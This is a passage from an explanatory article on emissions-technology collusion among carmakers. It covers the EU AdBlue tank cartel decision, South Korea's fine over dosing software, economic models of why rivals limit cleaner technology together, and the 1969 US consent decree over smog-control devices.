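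The agreed range removed that choice. Drivers notice how often they have to refill, and the law requires carmakers to tell them how often to expect it. Because every company had agreed to a range of 10,000 km, none could win customers by promising fewer refills, and none had to worry that its cars would seem less convenient than its rivals'. A company that wanted to use more AdBlue would have had to break the agreement on either tank size or range, and buyers and rivals could see both.

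The shared consumption figure made the small tank look adequate. At 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km, a car would need 8 to 10 litres for 10,000 km. A company that assumed 1.5 litres per 1,000 km, to allow for motorway driving or for cleaning the exhaust more than the limit required, would have concluded that the tank was too small. By exchanging figures for individual models, the companies also learned how much AdBlue their rivals intended to use, and so roughly how far they planned to reduce emissions.

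A company could have fitted a larger tank than agreed and used the extra AdBlue for cleaner exhaust. The companies' signals about over-fulfilment, which means cleaning beyond the legal requirements, gave its rivals less reason to expect this. According to the Commission, as quoted by DieselNet, the companies "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct" on such cleaning.

### Der Spiegel's 19 litres

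According to the magazine, the companies knowingly chose a tank that was too small. Transport & Environment's *Das Kartell, and why we can't go on regulating the car industry* says the makers had agreed that SCR needed at least 19 litres of AdBlue, but settled on 8 litres for Europe, where emissions controls were laxer. They were trying to avoid "an arms race of tank sizes", according to the report as quoted by Transport & Environment.

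The Commission's figures suggest a less damning explanation of the gap. If the 19 litres had to last from one yearly service to the next, about 20,000 km, the makers were assuming a dosage of 0.95 litres per 1,000 km. That is within the range of 0.8 to 1.0 litres on which the June 2009 agreement was based. Both tanks would then have been designed for the same dosage, and the smaller one would have needed refilling twice as often.

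On that reading, the companies planned to make drivers refill between services, at pumps that mostly did not exist yet, rather than to give their SCR systems less AdBlue than they had earlier estimated. The plan still left no spare AdBlue for cleaning beyond what they had assumed. It also created a temptation to inject less, because that would make the small tank last longer if a company later found that customers would not refill it.

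### The tanks that the companies actually fitted

The Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen never introduced the uniform tank sizes or ranges they had agreed on, and that the tanks in their cars remained much larger than those they had discussed.

BMW argued in its defence that the talks had "no influence whatsoever" on its product decisions and did customers no harm, according to Rebstock in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, the company's statement on the day of the decision. BMW said the talks were meant to get the petroleum industry to build AdBlue pumps, without which drivers could not refill. When it became clear that the pumps would not arrive soon, BMW said, it designed its cars with tanks and ranges well above the agreed ones and put two tanks in most of them. It added that the talks were not secret, since the carmakers had openly told the petroleum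 industry and their trade associations about their aims.

The story about the pumps is plausible. A range of 10,000 km makes sense only if drivers can refill between services, and a carmaker that expected no pumps would have good reason to fit a larger tank. An oil company deciding whether to install pumps would want to know how much AdBlue drivers would buy, but it would need only a total for the whole market. The carmakers did not have to tell each other the tank size and consumption of individual models, and they had no need to signal that they would not clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission's competition department made a similar distinction in a letter on the day of the decision. It did not object to the talks about supplying AdBlue, as long as the companies shared data on expected demand only in anonymous and aggregated form.

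BMW's own wording also weakens its claim that these were merely discussions. In the settlement it acknowledged "excessive transparency" about tank sizes, ranges and consumption, which sounds like only an exchange of information. But when it explained why its tanks were larger, it compared them with the dimensions "agreed in the working groups".

The Commission accepted that the companies had not introduced the small tanks, but did not think this excused them. It treated the conduct as a restriction by object, so it did not have to show any effect on the cars. In the same letter, it wrote that the conduct was "by its very nature capable of restricting competition" over tank sizes, refill ranges and cleaning beyond the legal requirements. The only mitigating circumstance it recognised was the novelty of the case.

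A better reason to doubt that the larger tanks settle the matter is that, by the equation above, a company can use a larger tank either to clean the exhaust more or to let the car go further between refills. A car that uses 1.0 litre per 1,000 km needs a 10-litre tank for 10,000 km and a 20-litre tank for 20,000 km, and its exhaust is equally dirty with both. BMW's tanks prove that it did not keep to the agreed sizes and ranges, but not that it or anyone else ignored the signals about over-fulfilment.

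The Commission "did not determine" whether the companies' cars met the emissions standards or cleaned their exhaust more than the standards required, according to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. Its decision so leaves open whether the cars would have been cleaner without the talks. Economists have since compared the tanks and road emissions of these carmakers' cars with those of their rivals, and the next section describes their results.

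### The charges that the Commission dropped

The 2021 decision is much narrower than the Commission's original case. On 5 April 2019 the Commission sent the companies a statement of objections, which set out its provisional charges. It alleged that from 2006 to 2014 they had coordinated their AdBlue dosing strategies, as well as their tank sizes and refill ranges, to limit how much AdBlue their cars used. It also alleged that they had delayed particle filters for petrol cars, as Auto Express' *EU accuses BMW, Daimler and VW of emissions collusion* reported.

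| | Charges in April 2019 | Decision in July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2006 to 2014 | 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014 |
| Tank sizes and refill ranges | Yes | Yes |
| AdBlue dosing strategies | Yes | No, only the exchange of assumed average consumption |
| Particle filters for petrol cars | Yes | No |

The petrol filters, which are unrelated to AdBlue, trap fine soot particles in the exhaust of engines that inject petrol directly into the cylinder. The Commission suspected the companies of agreeing to hold these filters back, which would have been more like the truck makers' agreement on Euro III than the agreement on tanks was. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Commission dropped this part of the case because it considered the evidence insufficient. It therefore made no finding that such an agreement existed, though one may have.

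According to Rebstock, the Commission had accused the companies of jointly developing software to restrict AdBlue dosing, but dropped the accusation after reading BMW's reply. This was potentially the most serious charge, because dosing software controls how much AdBlue a car injects at any moment, while the tank size only limits how much it can use on average. BMW had set aside about €1.4 billion when the Commission brought the charges, and released about €1 billion of it in May 2021, after most of them had been dropped.

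The competition department said in its letter of 8 July 2021 that it saw no reason to investigate further "the joint development of a software platform for AdBlue dosing as such". Each manufacturer entered its own data for each model, and those data determined how the car used the software. The department also saw no sign that developing the platform together made SCR systems less effective.

The words "as such" limit the department's approval. Rivals may share the program that controls an injector, much as they might share a design for the injector, but the department did not approve in its letter an agreement on how little AdBlue the program should inject.

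### South Korea and the dosing software

In February 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission, South Korea's competition authority, punished the same companies for an agreement of that kind. It found that Mercedes-Benz (as Daimler was by then called), BMW, Audi and Volkswagen had agreed at a meeting in Stuttgart to adopt software that used a "dual injection" method to reduce AdBlue consumption. Lee's *Fair Trade Commission imposes 40 billion KRW fine on Mercedes-Benz, BMW* dates the meeting to September 2006, while Daum's *German carmakers fined over emissions collusion* gives June 2006.

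A Korean official said that software with a single injection method is designed to inject as much AdBlue as possible. The dual method adds a "switch" that makes the car use less. According to Lee, the companies wanted to save AdBlue so that they could fit smaller tanks, which would also improve fuel economy. If the Korean authority was right, they had already linked a lower dosage to a smaller tank three years before the June 2009 meeting in Europe.

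The authority concluded that the companies had blocked research into injection methods that would have removed as much NOx as possible, and so kept cleaner diesel cars off the market. It called the case its first against collusion over technology to reduce vehicle emissions. KED Global's *S.Korea to fine German carmakers for alleged R&D collusion* reported the authority's view that companies compete on "eco-friendliness" as well as on price and quantity. The European Commission had reasoned similarly about over-fulfilment.

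The South Korean authority condemned an agreement on which injection method the software would use, but not the shared software platform itself. The Commission had made a similar allegation in 2019, covering dosing strategies from 2006 onwards, and then dropped it. The two authorities also seem to have understood the facts differently. The Commission's competition department stressed that each manufacturer set up the software individually for its own cars, whereas the Korean authority found that the companies had together made a central choice about dosing.

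In the European case, the companies never introduced the tanks they had agreed on. The Korean authority, however, found that they went on to make and sell diesel cars with software that reflected the Stuttgart agreement. BMW's defence that the talks changed nothing in its cars was about the tank discussions and does not address this finding.

The authority fined the carmakers a total of 42.3 billion won, about $33 million. Mercedes-Benz was fined 20.7 billion won, BMW 15.7 billion and Audi 6 billion, while Volkswagen was not fined because it had no relevant revenue (Rappler, 2023). Mercedes-Benz said it had cooperated fully and would not have to pay, and pointed to the outcome of the European investigation.

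The Korean finding bears more directly on actual emissions than the European one, because the software was in cars that people bought. It still does not show how much NOx the agreement added. Working that out would require knowing how much AdBlue each company would have injected if it had chosen its method alone, and some might have chosen the dual method anyway to save space and fuel.

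## Why rivals gain from holding back together

A carmaker can fit a small AdBlue tank without its rivals' consent, and it risks a cartel fine by asking for it. Economists have two explanations for why BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen still wanted to decide together, and the two start from opposite assumptions about car buyers.

If buyers value cleaner exhaust, each maker has to keep up with its rivals' improvements, and an agreement to hold back saves all of them the expense. If buyers do not care, a maker wins no customers by cutting emissions, and its only reason to cut them is the penalty for breaking the emissions rules. An agreement can still benefit the makers in that case, because a maker that breaks the rules along with its rivals may expect a smaller penalty than one that breaks them alone.

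### Escaping a costly contest

Suppose two carmakers each earn 100 from diesels that just meet the legal limit (all the figures are invented). One fits a bigger tank, advertises the cleaner exhaust and wins customers. Its profit rises to 110 despite the cost of the tank, while its rival's falls to 85. The rival then fits a bigger tank too, and both end up earning 94. Neither can return to the small tank without losing customers. If they had agreed beforehand to stay at the limit, each would still be earning 100.

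*When to give the green light to green agreements*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, presents the AdBlue case as a real example of this situation, in which the technology would not have been profitable enough if every manufacturer had adopted it. The Commission's account also fits, because it condemned the companies for removing uncertainty about whether they would clean exhaust beyond the legal requirements. There would have been little uncertainty if none of them had any reason to do so.

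The contest explanation fits truck makers even better. Hauliers could get tax incentives for cleaner trucks, and they ordered Euro IV and Euro V engines well before the deadlines, so a truck maker that launched early could expect sales that its rivals would miss.

It is less clear that car buyers would have paid. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimated how much European buyers valued different features and found no statistically significant demand for SCR or for a larger AdBlue tank. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some demand, but the researchers give other reasons to doubt it. Owner's manuals and dealers seldom mentioned the size of the tank. If customers had wanted SCR, makers could have offered it years earlier as an option, as they do with engines and interiors, but most waited for Euro 6.

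Even if buyers did not care about NOx, makers could also have competed to offer fewer refills. They would have fitted larger AdBlue tanks, which cost more and take up luggage space, possibly without making any car's exhaust cleaner. The agreed refill distance would have prevented that competition too.

### Breaking a rule together

The study by Alé-Chilet and colleagues, published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, models a market in which buyers do not pay for clean exhaust. Cleaning more requires a bigger tank, which costs money and takes up luggage space, so a maker earns less from sales when it cleans more and earns more when its rivals clean more. The regulator can see the tanks but does not know how much NOx each engine produces, so it cannot tell without an inspection whether a tank is large enough. No maker in the model cleans more than the rule requires, since that would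 cost money and earn nothing.

A maker joins an agreement to clean less only if it satisfies this condition:

π(J) − EK(J) − EA ≥ π(N) − EK(N)

- J is the set of cleaning levels, one for each maker, that the group proposes. N is the set that the makers would choose independently.
- π is the maker's profit from selling cars, before any penalty.
- EK is the penalty that the maker expects for breaking the emissions rule. It equals the probability of an inspection multiplied by the cost of getting caught, which includes fines, legal costs and a damaged reputation.
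- EA is the cartel fine that the maker expects. It appears only on the left because only makers that collude run this risk.

The study's Proposition 1 follows from this condition. If a maker joins an agreement to clean less, it must expect a lower penalty than if it had made the same cut alone. The difference must be at least as large as the sales profit it gives up by having its rivals cut too:

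EK(alone) − EK(J) ≥ π(alone) − π(J)

"Alone" means that this maker cuts to the level in the proposal while the others stay at N.

A maker joins an agreement only if that is at least as good for it as having no agreement. Having no agreement must be at least as good as shrinking its tanks alone, or the maker would already have shrunk them. Joining is therefore at least as good as shrinking them alone. But a maker that acts alone earns more from sales than one that joins, because its rivals still carry the bigger tanks. Joining can make up for that only by lowering the maker's penalty.

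In the model, if the penalty did not depend on each other's choices, rivals would want to agree to clean more than they would separately, because each benefits when the others fit bulky, expensive tanks. In the contest explanation, a rival's cleaner car takes customers away, so makers want to agree to clean less even without penalties.

### An example with two firms

The table shows what one firm earns in an invented market with two identical firms. Each can comply with the emissions rule or do less cleaning than the rule requires.

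| | Its rival complies | Its rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| The firm complies | 100 | 90 |
| The firm cuts | 112 − 15 = 97 | 104 − 2 = 102 |

A firm that cuts alone earns 112 from its cheaper and roomier cars but expects a penalty of 15. That leaves 97, which is less than the 100 it would earn by complying. If both firms cut, neither has an advantage over the other and each earns only 104 from sales, but the expected penalty falls to 2. That leaves each firm with 102, which is more than it would earn by complying.

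Now suppose the expected penalty is the same whether one firm cuts or both do. Cutting together beats complying only if the penalty is below 4, because 104 minus the penalty has to exceed 100. But if the penalty is below 12, each firm will cut without an agreement, because 112 minus the penalty also exceeds 100, so the firms would never need to collude. An agreement is useful to them only because the penalty shrinks when they act together.

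An expected cartel fine of 3 removes the gain, because each firm would then earn 99 from cutting together, less than the 100 it earns by complying. A competition authority can therefore support an emissions rule that other authorities enforce badly. Marco Colino (2024), in *Antitrust's Environmental Footprint*, similarly suggests that punishing cartels that hamper green innovation could indirectly benefit the environment. But firms must find the threat of a fine credible. The German carmakers put their coordination in writing, and Alé-Chilet and colleagues take this as a sign that the carmakers may have expected no cartel fine at all.

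### Why the penalty shrinks

Part of the penalty for getting caught is a damaged reputation, which hurts each maker less if the authorities catch several at once. Customers who lose trust in BMW can buy a Mercedes instead, unless they distrust Mercedes too. Alé-Chilet and colleagues simulated a loss of trust that would cost each of the three German groups €137 million if it hit them all together. If it hit only one group, the loss would be €186 million for BMW, €175 million for Daimler or €242 million for Volkswagen.

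Authorities may also hesitate to punish an entire industry. Member states enforced the emissions standards, and carmaking employs 11% of Germany's manufacturing workers. The study suggests fines that rise with the number of violators, to cancel the advantage of sharing the blame.

Rivals that all break the rule also have no motive to report each other. A maker that breaks it alone takes sales from competitors that comply, which gives them good reason to go to the regulator. According to the study's estimates, if Daimler alone had fitted small tanks, it would have gained €177 million, while BMW would have lost €31 million and Volkswagen €53 million. A competitor that also has small tanks loses less, and would draw attention to itself by complaining. Regulators could give companies more reason to report emissions violations by rewarding those that do, much as the Commission rewards cartel members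 that inform.

Finally, when all makers hold back, the regulator has no cleaner rival to compare them with. It does not know how much AdBlue a particular engine needs, but it can notice when one maker's tanks are much smaller than everyone else's. The study found that each German group's tanks would have stood out if the rest of the industry had complied. Der Spiegel wrote that if one maker had fitted larger tanks, the authorities "would probably have become suspicious" about why its cars needed so much more AdBlue. Inspectors could treat similar tanks across an industry as a possible sign of collusion.

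The Volkswagen scandal suggests that having more violators does not make discovery more likely, even though an inspection of any one of them might expose the rest. Independent investigators in the United States uncovered the scandal because they wanted to know how Volkswagen could sell clean diesels when American makers could not. In Europe, almost every maker sold diesels that exceeded the limit on the road, and the regulator did not investigate despite doubts raised by outside groups. The economists could not work out how much each of the three mechanisms had contributed because they had only one cartel to study.

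### The temptation to cheat

Members of an agreement may do better by secretly breaking it. The next table uses the invented profits from the two examples above.

| Each firm's profit | No agreement | Both keep the agreement | One firm breaks it while the other keeps it (profit of the firm that breaks it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to avoid a contest | 94 | 100 | 110 |
| Agreement to break an emissions rule | 100 | 102 | 90 |

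In the contest, a firm that secretly prepares a cleaner car earns 110 instead of 100, so each firm has reason to distrust the other. The truck makers had this problem in 2004, when one launched its Euro IV technology before the agreed date.

In the agreement to break a rule, a firm's profit falls from 102 to 90 if it goes back to complying, because it pays for the larger tank and loses some customers to its rival. The firms therefore don't have to police each other, and need only be confident that both will fit the smaller tank. They can get that confidence by talking.

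Real carmakers can choose from more than two tank sizes, and a small breach of the agreement may be profitable even when a large one is not. A firm in the example that fitted a slightly bigger tank than agreed might earn 103 from sales and expect a penalty of 0.5, leaving it with 102.5. The study's estimates suggest that the German groups were in this position and would have gained by fitting larger tanks in 69 of the 71 model generations examined.

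The group's internal documents also suggest that its members were under pressure to fit larger tanks. The members had discussed AdBlue tanks as early as 2006, but their first agreement failed to keep the tanks small, and the phrase "urgent need for cooperation" appears in an internal report. In May 2014 Audi warned in an email that Euro 6 could require more AdBlue and therefore costly larger tanks.

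Members of a price cartel can punish a cheat by starting a price war. The German carmakers had worked together on research since the 1990s, so they could instead threaten to exclude a cheat from future projects. A member will keep to the agreement if those projects are worth more to it than the gains from cheating.

The same threat discourages firms from reporting the cartel. A firm that reports it escapes the cartel fine but loses its place in the joint research, and may also expose its own breach of the emissions rules. Alé-Chilet and colleagues could not measure how strong the threat was because the joint research was not public. They describe no case in which the group carried out the threat.

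### Tanks, emissions and costs

The study covers new cars registered between 2007 and 2018 in Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, which make up about 90% of the European market. The economists combined sales and prices with tank sizes and luggage space from ADAC, a German motoring association. They also used about a thousand road tests by the company Emissions Analytics.

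SCR diesels approved under the old laboratory test had AdBlue tanks of 16 litres on average. The economists estimate that these cars needed tanks of about 30 litres to stay within the NOx limit on the road. Those tested on the road emitted about three times the limit on average. The German groups' AdBlue dosages were about 8% lower than those of other makers, after allowing for differences such as engine size and weight. Under the stricter test that followed, the German groups raised their dosages above those of other makers, which they could probably have done earlier, and their cars' road emissions fell sharply.

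The figure of 30 litres assumes that a car needs a dosage of 3%, as engineers had found in tests. If 2% is enough, the average car needs only about 20 litres, and a third of the models already had a large enough tank. Chemically, a litre of AdBlue can remove at most about 27 milligrams of NOx per kilometre over 20,000 km, so a car that emits three times the limit needs at least six more litres to comply, or about 22 in total.

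In the road tests, emissions were only about 8 milligrams per kilometre lower for each extra litre of tank capacity. Some makers may have fitted larger tanks so that vehicles could go further between refills, or because their engines were dirtier.

The economists put the cost of a larger tank at €42 per litre and estimated that buyers would have paid €231 to keep the luggage space that a large enough tank takes up. They used these figures to calculate who gained and who lost from the agreement, compared with two possible scenarios without it.

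| Effect of the agreement (billions of euros) | If the German groups would have matched other makers' dosages | If all makers would have complied on the road |
|---|---|---|
| German groups' profits | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| Other makers' profits | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Benefit to car buyers | +0.52 | +1.97 |
| Harm to health from NOx | −2.18 | −7.89 |
| Total | −1.57 | −5.57 |

A price cartel moves money from buyers to sellers. Here, both buyers and the German groups gained, because small tanks saved luggage space and production costs, while the harm fell on everyone who breathed the exhaust. In the second scenario, the agreement added 111,000 tonnes of NOx. The economists counted only the harm from the fine particles that NOx helps form, leaving out ozone and crop damage.

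Under Proposition 1, the agreement must have lowered the German groups' expected penalties by at least €69 million in the first scenario and €345 million in the second, compared with what each group would have faced for making the same cuts alone.

Other makers lost sales to the roomier German cars, but by fitting small tanks too, they earned €327 million more than they would have by complying while the German groups did not.

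In the second scenario, the German groups gained €0.41 billion and everyone else lost €5.98 billion. The study calculated that joining the agreement was worthwhile if the groups thought the chance of having to pay for that loss was below about 7%. In the first scenario, the threshold was 11%.

### What the carmakers would have done separately

Nobody can observe the tank sizes that the German groups would have chosen without the agreement, so the economists estimated them in two ways.

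For the higher estimate, the economists started with the carmakers outside the group, which chose their tank sizes independently. Such a maker enlarges a tank until one more litre would cost it more in profit than it would save in expected penalties. From the tank sizes in 69 model generations, the economists inferred how quickly these makers expected the penalty to fall as the tank grew. They then asked what the German groups would have done if they had expected similar penalties. By their calculation, every maker in the industry would have enlarged its tanks until its cars complied on the road.

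For the lower estimate, they assumed only that the German groups would have matched other makers' typical dosage. That would have raised the groups' median dosage from 1.5% to 2.1%, equivalent to a median tank about five litres larger.

The higher estimate depends on the assumption that German and foreign makers expected similar penalties. But the study also argues that a national authority may be reluctant to punish an important domestic industry. If the German groups expected leniency even when they acted separately, they would have fitted smaller tanks than the estimate implies. The calculation also relies on few observations, and the results became imprecise when the economists tried other versions.

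The lower estimate avoids these problems, but it attributes the whole difference in dosage between the German groups and other makers to the agreement. Some of that difference may have arisen because their engines differed.

In both estimates, the economists assume that a tank must last a year, or 20,000 km. But in June 2009 the German carmakers agreed on half that distance, which allows twice the dosage from the same tank. The economists acknowledge that if more frequent refills were cheaper than larger tanks, their estimates of what makers and buyers gained are too high.

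An earlier version of the study (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2022) put the reduction in expected penalties at €188 million to €976 million, almost three times the published figures. Both versions found that the harm to health outweighed the gains to manufacturers and buyers, so that conclusion deserves more confidence than any particular amount.

The study seems to contradict the Commission's account. The Commission described an understanding not to clean exhaust better than the law required, which implies that at least one company might otherwise have done so. In the study's model, no maker would exceed the legal requirement, and most of the real cars did not meet the limit on the road. Alé-Chilet and colleagues attribute the difference to the Commission's limited powers, since only the member states could decide whether the cars complied with the emissions rules.

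Much of the contradiction comes from two meanings of compliance. In the study, it means meeting the limit on the road, but until 2017 the numerical limit applied only in the laboratory. A car could pass the laboratory test, emit three times as much on the road and still be able to do better than the test required. The Commission could count using more AdBlue in such a car as over-fulfilment, while the economists could count it as a step towards compliance.

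The two accounts still differ on why a carmaker would have taken that step. The internal documents are more about regulation than about customer demand for cleaner cars. According to a 2011 report, Euro 6 would require 50% more AdBlue, and the chassis managers preferred small tanks because they were light and cheap and left room for golf bags. This evidence favours the penalty explanation for the cars, while the early orders and tax incentives favour the contest explanation for the trucks. The Commission also did not accuse the truck makers of evading the standards.

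### Would rivals agree to be greener?

The carmakers agreed to hold back, but some companies and lawyers want competition law to allow agreements with the opposite aim. They argue that no company can afford to be the first to sell a greener, more expensive product, so rivals should be free to make the change together. Holmes (2020) argued in *Climate change, sustainability, and competition law* that the law need not prevent such cooperation.

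Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, examined whether permission of this kind would actually make products greener. In their model, two firms first choose the green quality of their products and then how much to produce. Buyers are willing to pay for green quality, as in the contest explanation. The price that firm 1 can charge is

p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

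where a reflects how much buyers value the ordinary product, v₁ is firm 1's green quality, and q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs. The symbol γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how readily buyers switch between the two products. Green quality costs a firm rv²/2, where r sets how expensive it is, so each improvement costs more than the last.

The table applies their formulas to an example in which γ is 0.5, r is 2 and the cost of producing a unit is 100 below a.

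| What the firms agree on | Green quality | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 50.8 | 1,850 |
| Green quality only | 19.0 | 47.6 | 1,905 |
| Output only | 33.3 | 44.4 | 1,852 |
| Green quality and output | 20.0 | 40.0 | 2,000 |

The firms are least green when they agree only on green quality. A firm that improves its product takes customers from its rival. A firm deciding alone ignores the rival's loss, but two firms deciding together take it into account, so they invest less and keep the savings.

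An agreement on output raises the profit on each sale, so firms compete for customers through green quality instead. In the basic model, green quality is always highest when firms agree on output only and lowest when they agree on green quality only.

Schinkel and Spiegel concluded that competition authorities may have their policy backwards when they tolerate agreements on sustainability but forbid agreements on output. But in *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022) extended the model to cases where green quality also changes the cost of production. They found that any output agreement that made consumers better off would make the firms worse off, so the firms would not agree to it.

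Schinkel and Treuren's *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* (2024) also considered firms that want to behave responsibly for its own sake. It found that agreements between firms on responsible behaviour weaken both this motive and the profit motive. It concluded that keeping competition and setting a stricter mandatory standard always does more than such agreements for the combined welfare of buyers and firms in the market. But such a standard works only if it is enforced. Diesel cars already had a mandatory standard, and according to the penalty explanation, the German carmakers colluded because the authorities enforced it weakly.

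The ranking can reverse when one firm's green investment also makes buyers willing to pay more for its rival's product. Each firm then invests too little on its own, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, an agreement on green quality produces greener products than competition once the share that spills over exceeds γ/2, which is 25% in the example above.

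Oxera based its reply to the critics of green agreements on such spillovers. They can arise when firms share a network that none of them would pay for alone, or when a bad reputation hurts a whole industry. Firms may also want to act together to avoid clumsy regulation. The AdBlue pumps that BMW said it wanted would have created such a spillover, since every maker's customers could have used them. A larger tank in a BMW would have benefited Daimler or Volkswagen much less.

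Oxera also illustrated the cost of going first with two firms that each earn 50 from ordinary products. If only one switches to green products, it earns 25 and its rival earns 60, but if both switch, each earns 50 again. The supermarket chain Lidl faced this problem in 2018, when it tried to sell only Fairtrade bananas in its German and Swiss shops. Its competitors did not follow, customers showed too little interest, and Lidl brought the cheaper bananas back.

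Yet a firm that loses by going green first may not want to do so even if its rivals join it. In another of Oxera's examples, buyers do not cover the extra cost, and each firm earns only 30 when both go green. Both would rather keep selling ordinary products, but they can still claim that competition law stops them from changing.

Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas (2022), in *Firm Competition and Cooperation with Norm-Based Preferences for Sustainability*, considered buyers influenced by what others buy. They used a Dutch survey in which 1,603 people chose between kinds of chicken meat. Respondents would pay markedly less for chicken raised in poorer conditions if they believed few others still bought it.

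Firms may keep selling the ordinary product when buyers will not pay enough for a greener one until it becomes normal. An agreement to switch together can help if the greener product attracts enough customers from other companies. Firms that already dominate the market have few such customers to win, and they may instead agree to keep the greener product out. Inderst and colleagues suggested BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen as a possible example because together they held more than 80% of Europe's premium car market.

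## Agreements not to install or advertise better technology: the 1969 American smog case and the 2025 recycling case

Rivals can hold back cleaner technology without agreeing on the design of any part, by promising not to install a new device before a common date or not to tell buyers which cars perform better. In January 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay installation, which they denied. In April 2025 carmakers in Europe admitted agreeing not to tell buyers which cars performed better, in a case about recycling old cars.

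### The American charges

On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, in a federal court in California. It sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which, like Article 101 in the EU, bans agreements that restrain trade. The department charged that since 1953 the companies had agreed to "eliminate all competition among themselves" in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and to stop competing for other people's patents on them. The wording appears in a court order attached to the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970).

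Time's report on the suit, *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, pointed out that the government had encouraged carmakers to work together on such devices. The Justice Department alleged that they had instead cooperated to impede pollution control. It listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them.

Washington and fourteen other states sued the same defendants in August 1970, on what they called "generally the same facts". They described the alleged scheme in more detail in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). According to the states, the carmakers had agreed to:

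- do all their work on pollution controls on a non-competitive basis;
- share their patents under a cross-licence that they signed on 1 July 1955 and renewed periodically;
- value outsiders' patents jointly, and insist that an outsider who licensed one of them offer the others equally good terms;
- install new equipment only on a date they had all accepted;
- restrict publicity about their research.

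The states alleged that the companies had agreed at least three times to try to delay a device, and described two of those agreements. The first concerned positive crankcase ventilation, which deals with gas that leaks past an engine's pistons into the crankcase below. Older engines let this gas escape into the air, while the device sends it back into the engine to burn. In 1961, the states said, the companies agreed not to fit it to cars sold outside California until the 1963 model year, although they could have fitted it nationwide for 1962 and at least some of them had been willing to.

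The second alleged delay, in late 1962 and 1963, concerned an improvement to the same device. California's pollution control board had already indicated that it would require the improvement.

A delay of one model year could affect millions of cars, because American factories were building 8.6 million a year by 1966 and a car built without the device was unlikely to get one later.

### From sharing patents to waiting for each other

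A shared patent licence can speed up the spread of a clean device, because no company can use a patent to keep it from the others. It also weakens the incentive to invent one, because a carmaker that pays for the research gets no royalties from its rivals and no feature that they lack. The carmaker can still gain a head start by launching first, unless it has also promised to wait for a common launch date.

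The alleged rules on outsiders' patents would have had a similar effect. An inventor with a good device could normally get four carmakers to bid against each other, but if they value the patent together, the inventor gets only one valuation. A carmaker also has little reason to pay extra to license the device first if it knows its rivals will get the same terms.

The parties did not dispute that the licence existed. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California lists many technical papers that the companies exchanged through the association's panels. On 17 December 1968, for example, less than four weeks before the government sued them, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors each presented a paper on its emission controls for 1970 models.

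The titles suggest that each company knew how its rivals planned to control emissions in the next model year, but they do not show that anyone agreed to wait. Many of the other papers were about test methods and measuring instruments, where carmakers and regulators had good reason to want a common approach.

### The decree and the missing trial

After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled through a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties agree on without a trial. The court entered it on 29 October 1969. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine, but they could no longer agree to:

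- delay a device or restrict each other's choice of installation date;
- restrict publicity about research;
- exchange unpublished company information on applied research, though they could still share basic research and test methods;
- pool future patents, value outsiders' patents jointly or demand equal terms for all;
- tell regulators jointly whether or when they could meet a standard, unless the regulator had authorised this in writing;
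- refrain from giving regulators their individual views.

They also had to withdraw from the 1955 licensing agreement within 120 days and let anyone who asked use the patents already covered by it without paying royalties.

The last two bans dealt with withholding information from regulators, which could matter more than withholding it from customers. A regulator setting a deadline depends on carmakers to tell it what is feasible. If they answer only through their association, the regulator may be told that a device is not ready even though one member has it working. A company that has to answer for itself is more likely to reveal that it has a working device, particularly if a strict deadline would hurt its rivals more.

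The carmakers continued to deny the charges. General Motors' lawyer told a court in April 1970 that the companies had settled to free their experts from litigation and "get on with the job". Chrysler's lawyer called the claims in the private lawsuits that followed "utterly without merit either factually or legally".

Many states, counties and cities had objected to the settlement. They wanted damages, which American antitrust law sets at three times the loss. If the government had won at trial, they could have used the judgment as initial proof in their own cases, but the law did not let them use a consent decree that way. They therefore asked for a trial or an admission of liability, but the companies made clear they would not settle if they had to admit anything.

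Critics also complained that the evidence would stay secret. A grand jury, which decides in private whether to bring criminal charges, had investigated for eighteen months and gathered what the judge called a "tremendous amount" of material. It was dissolved without indicting anyone. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), all parties accepted a compromise in which the Justice Department kept the evidence and people suing for damages could subpoena it if they showed good cause. The critics were therefore right that the public would not see the evidence, but states and cities suing for damages could still seek it.

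Attorney General John Mitchell defended the settlement by saying that a trial might take ten years and would hold up efforts to get the companies to act. This was a serious argument if the aim was cleaner cars soon, but the settlement left the alleged delays unproven. The states' complaint is not independent evidence of them, since the states said they had known nothing of the conspiracy until the government sued. A trial could have tested the allegation about 1961, which involves a named device, a model year and carmakers said to have been willing to go ahead.

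The decree lasted longer than the government intended. In August 1981 the Justice Department and the companies obtained a court order relaxing it. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected, and Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, set the order aside because the parties had not followed the legal procedure for changing a decree. The version the court approved in November 1982 still banned agreements to delay a device, but it let the companies do lawful joint research and make joint statements to regulators. They only had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement to restrict publicity. The whole decree was to expire five years later.

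### The recycling agreements

An EU directive of 2000 requires carmakers to arrange for owners to hand in a worthless old car for recycling free of charge. EU law also required at least 85% of a car to be recyclable, and encouraged carmakers to use more recycled material but set no minimum. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1738* to replace these rules.

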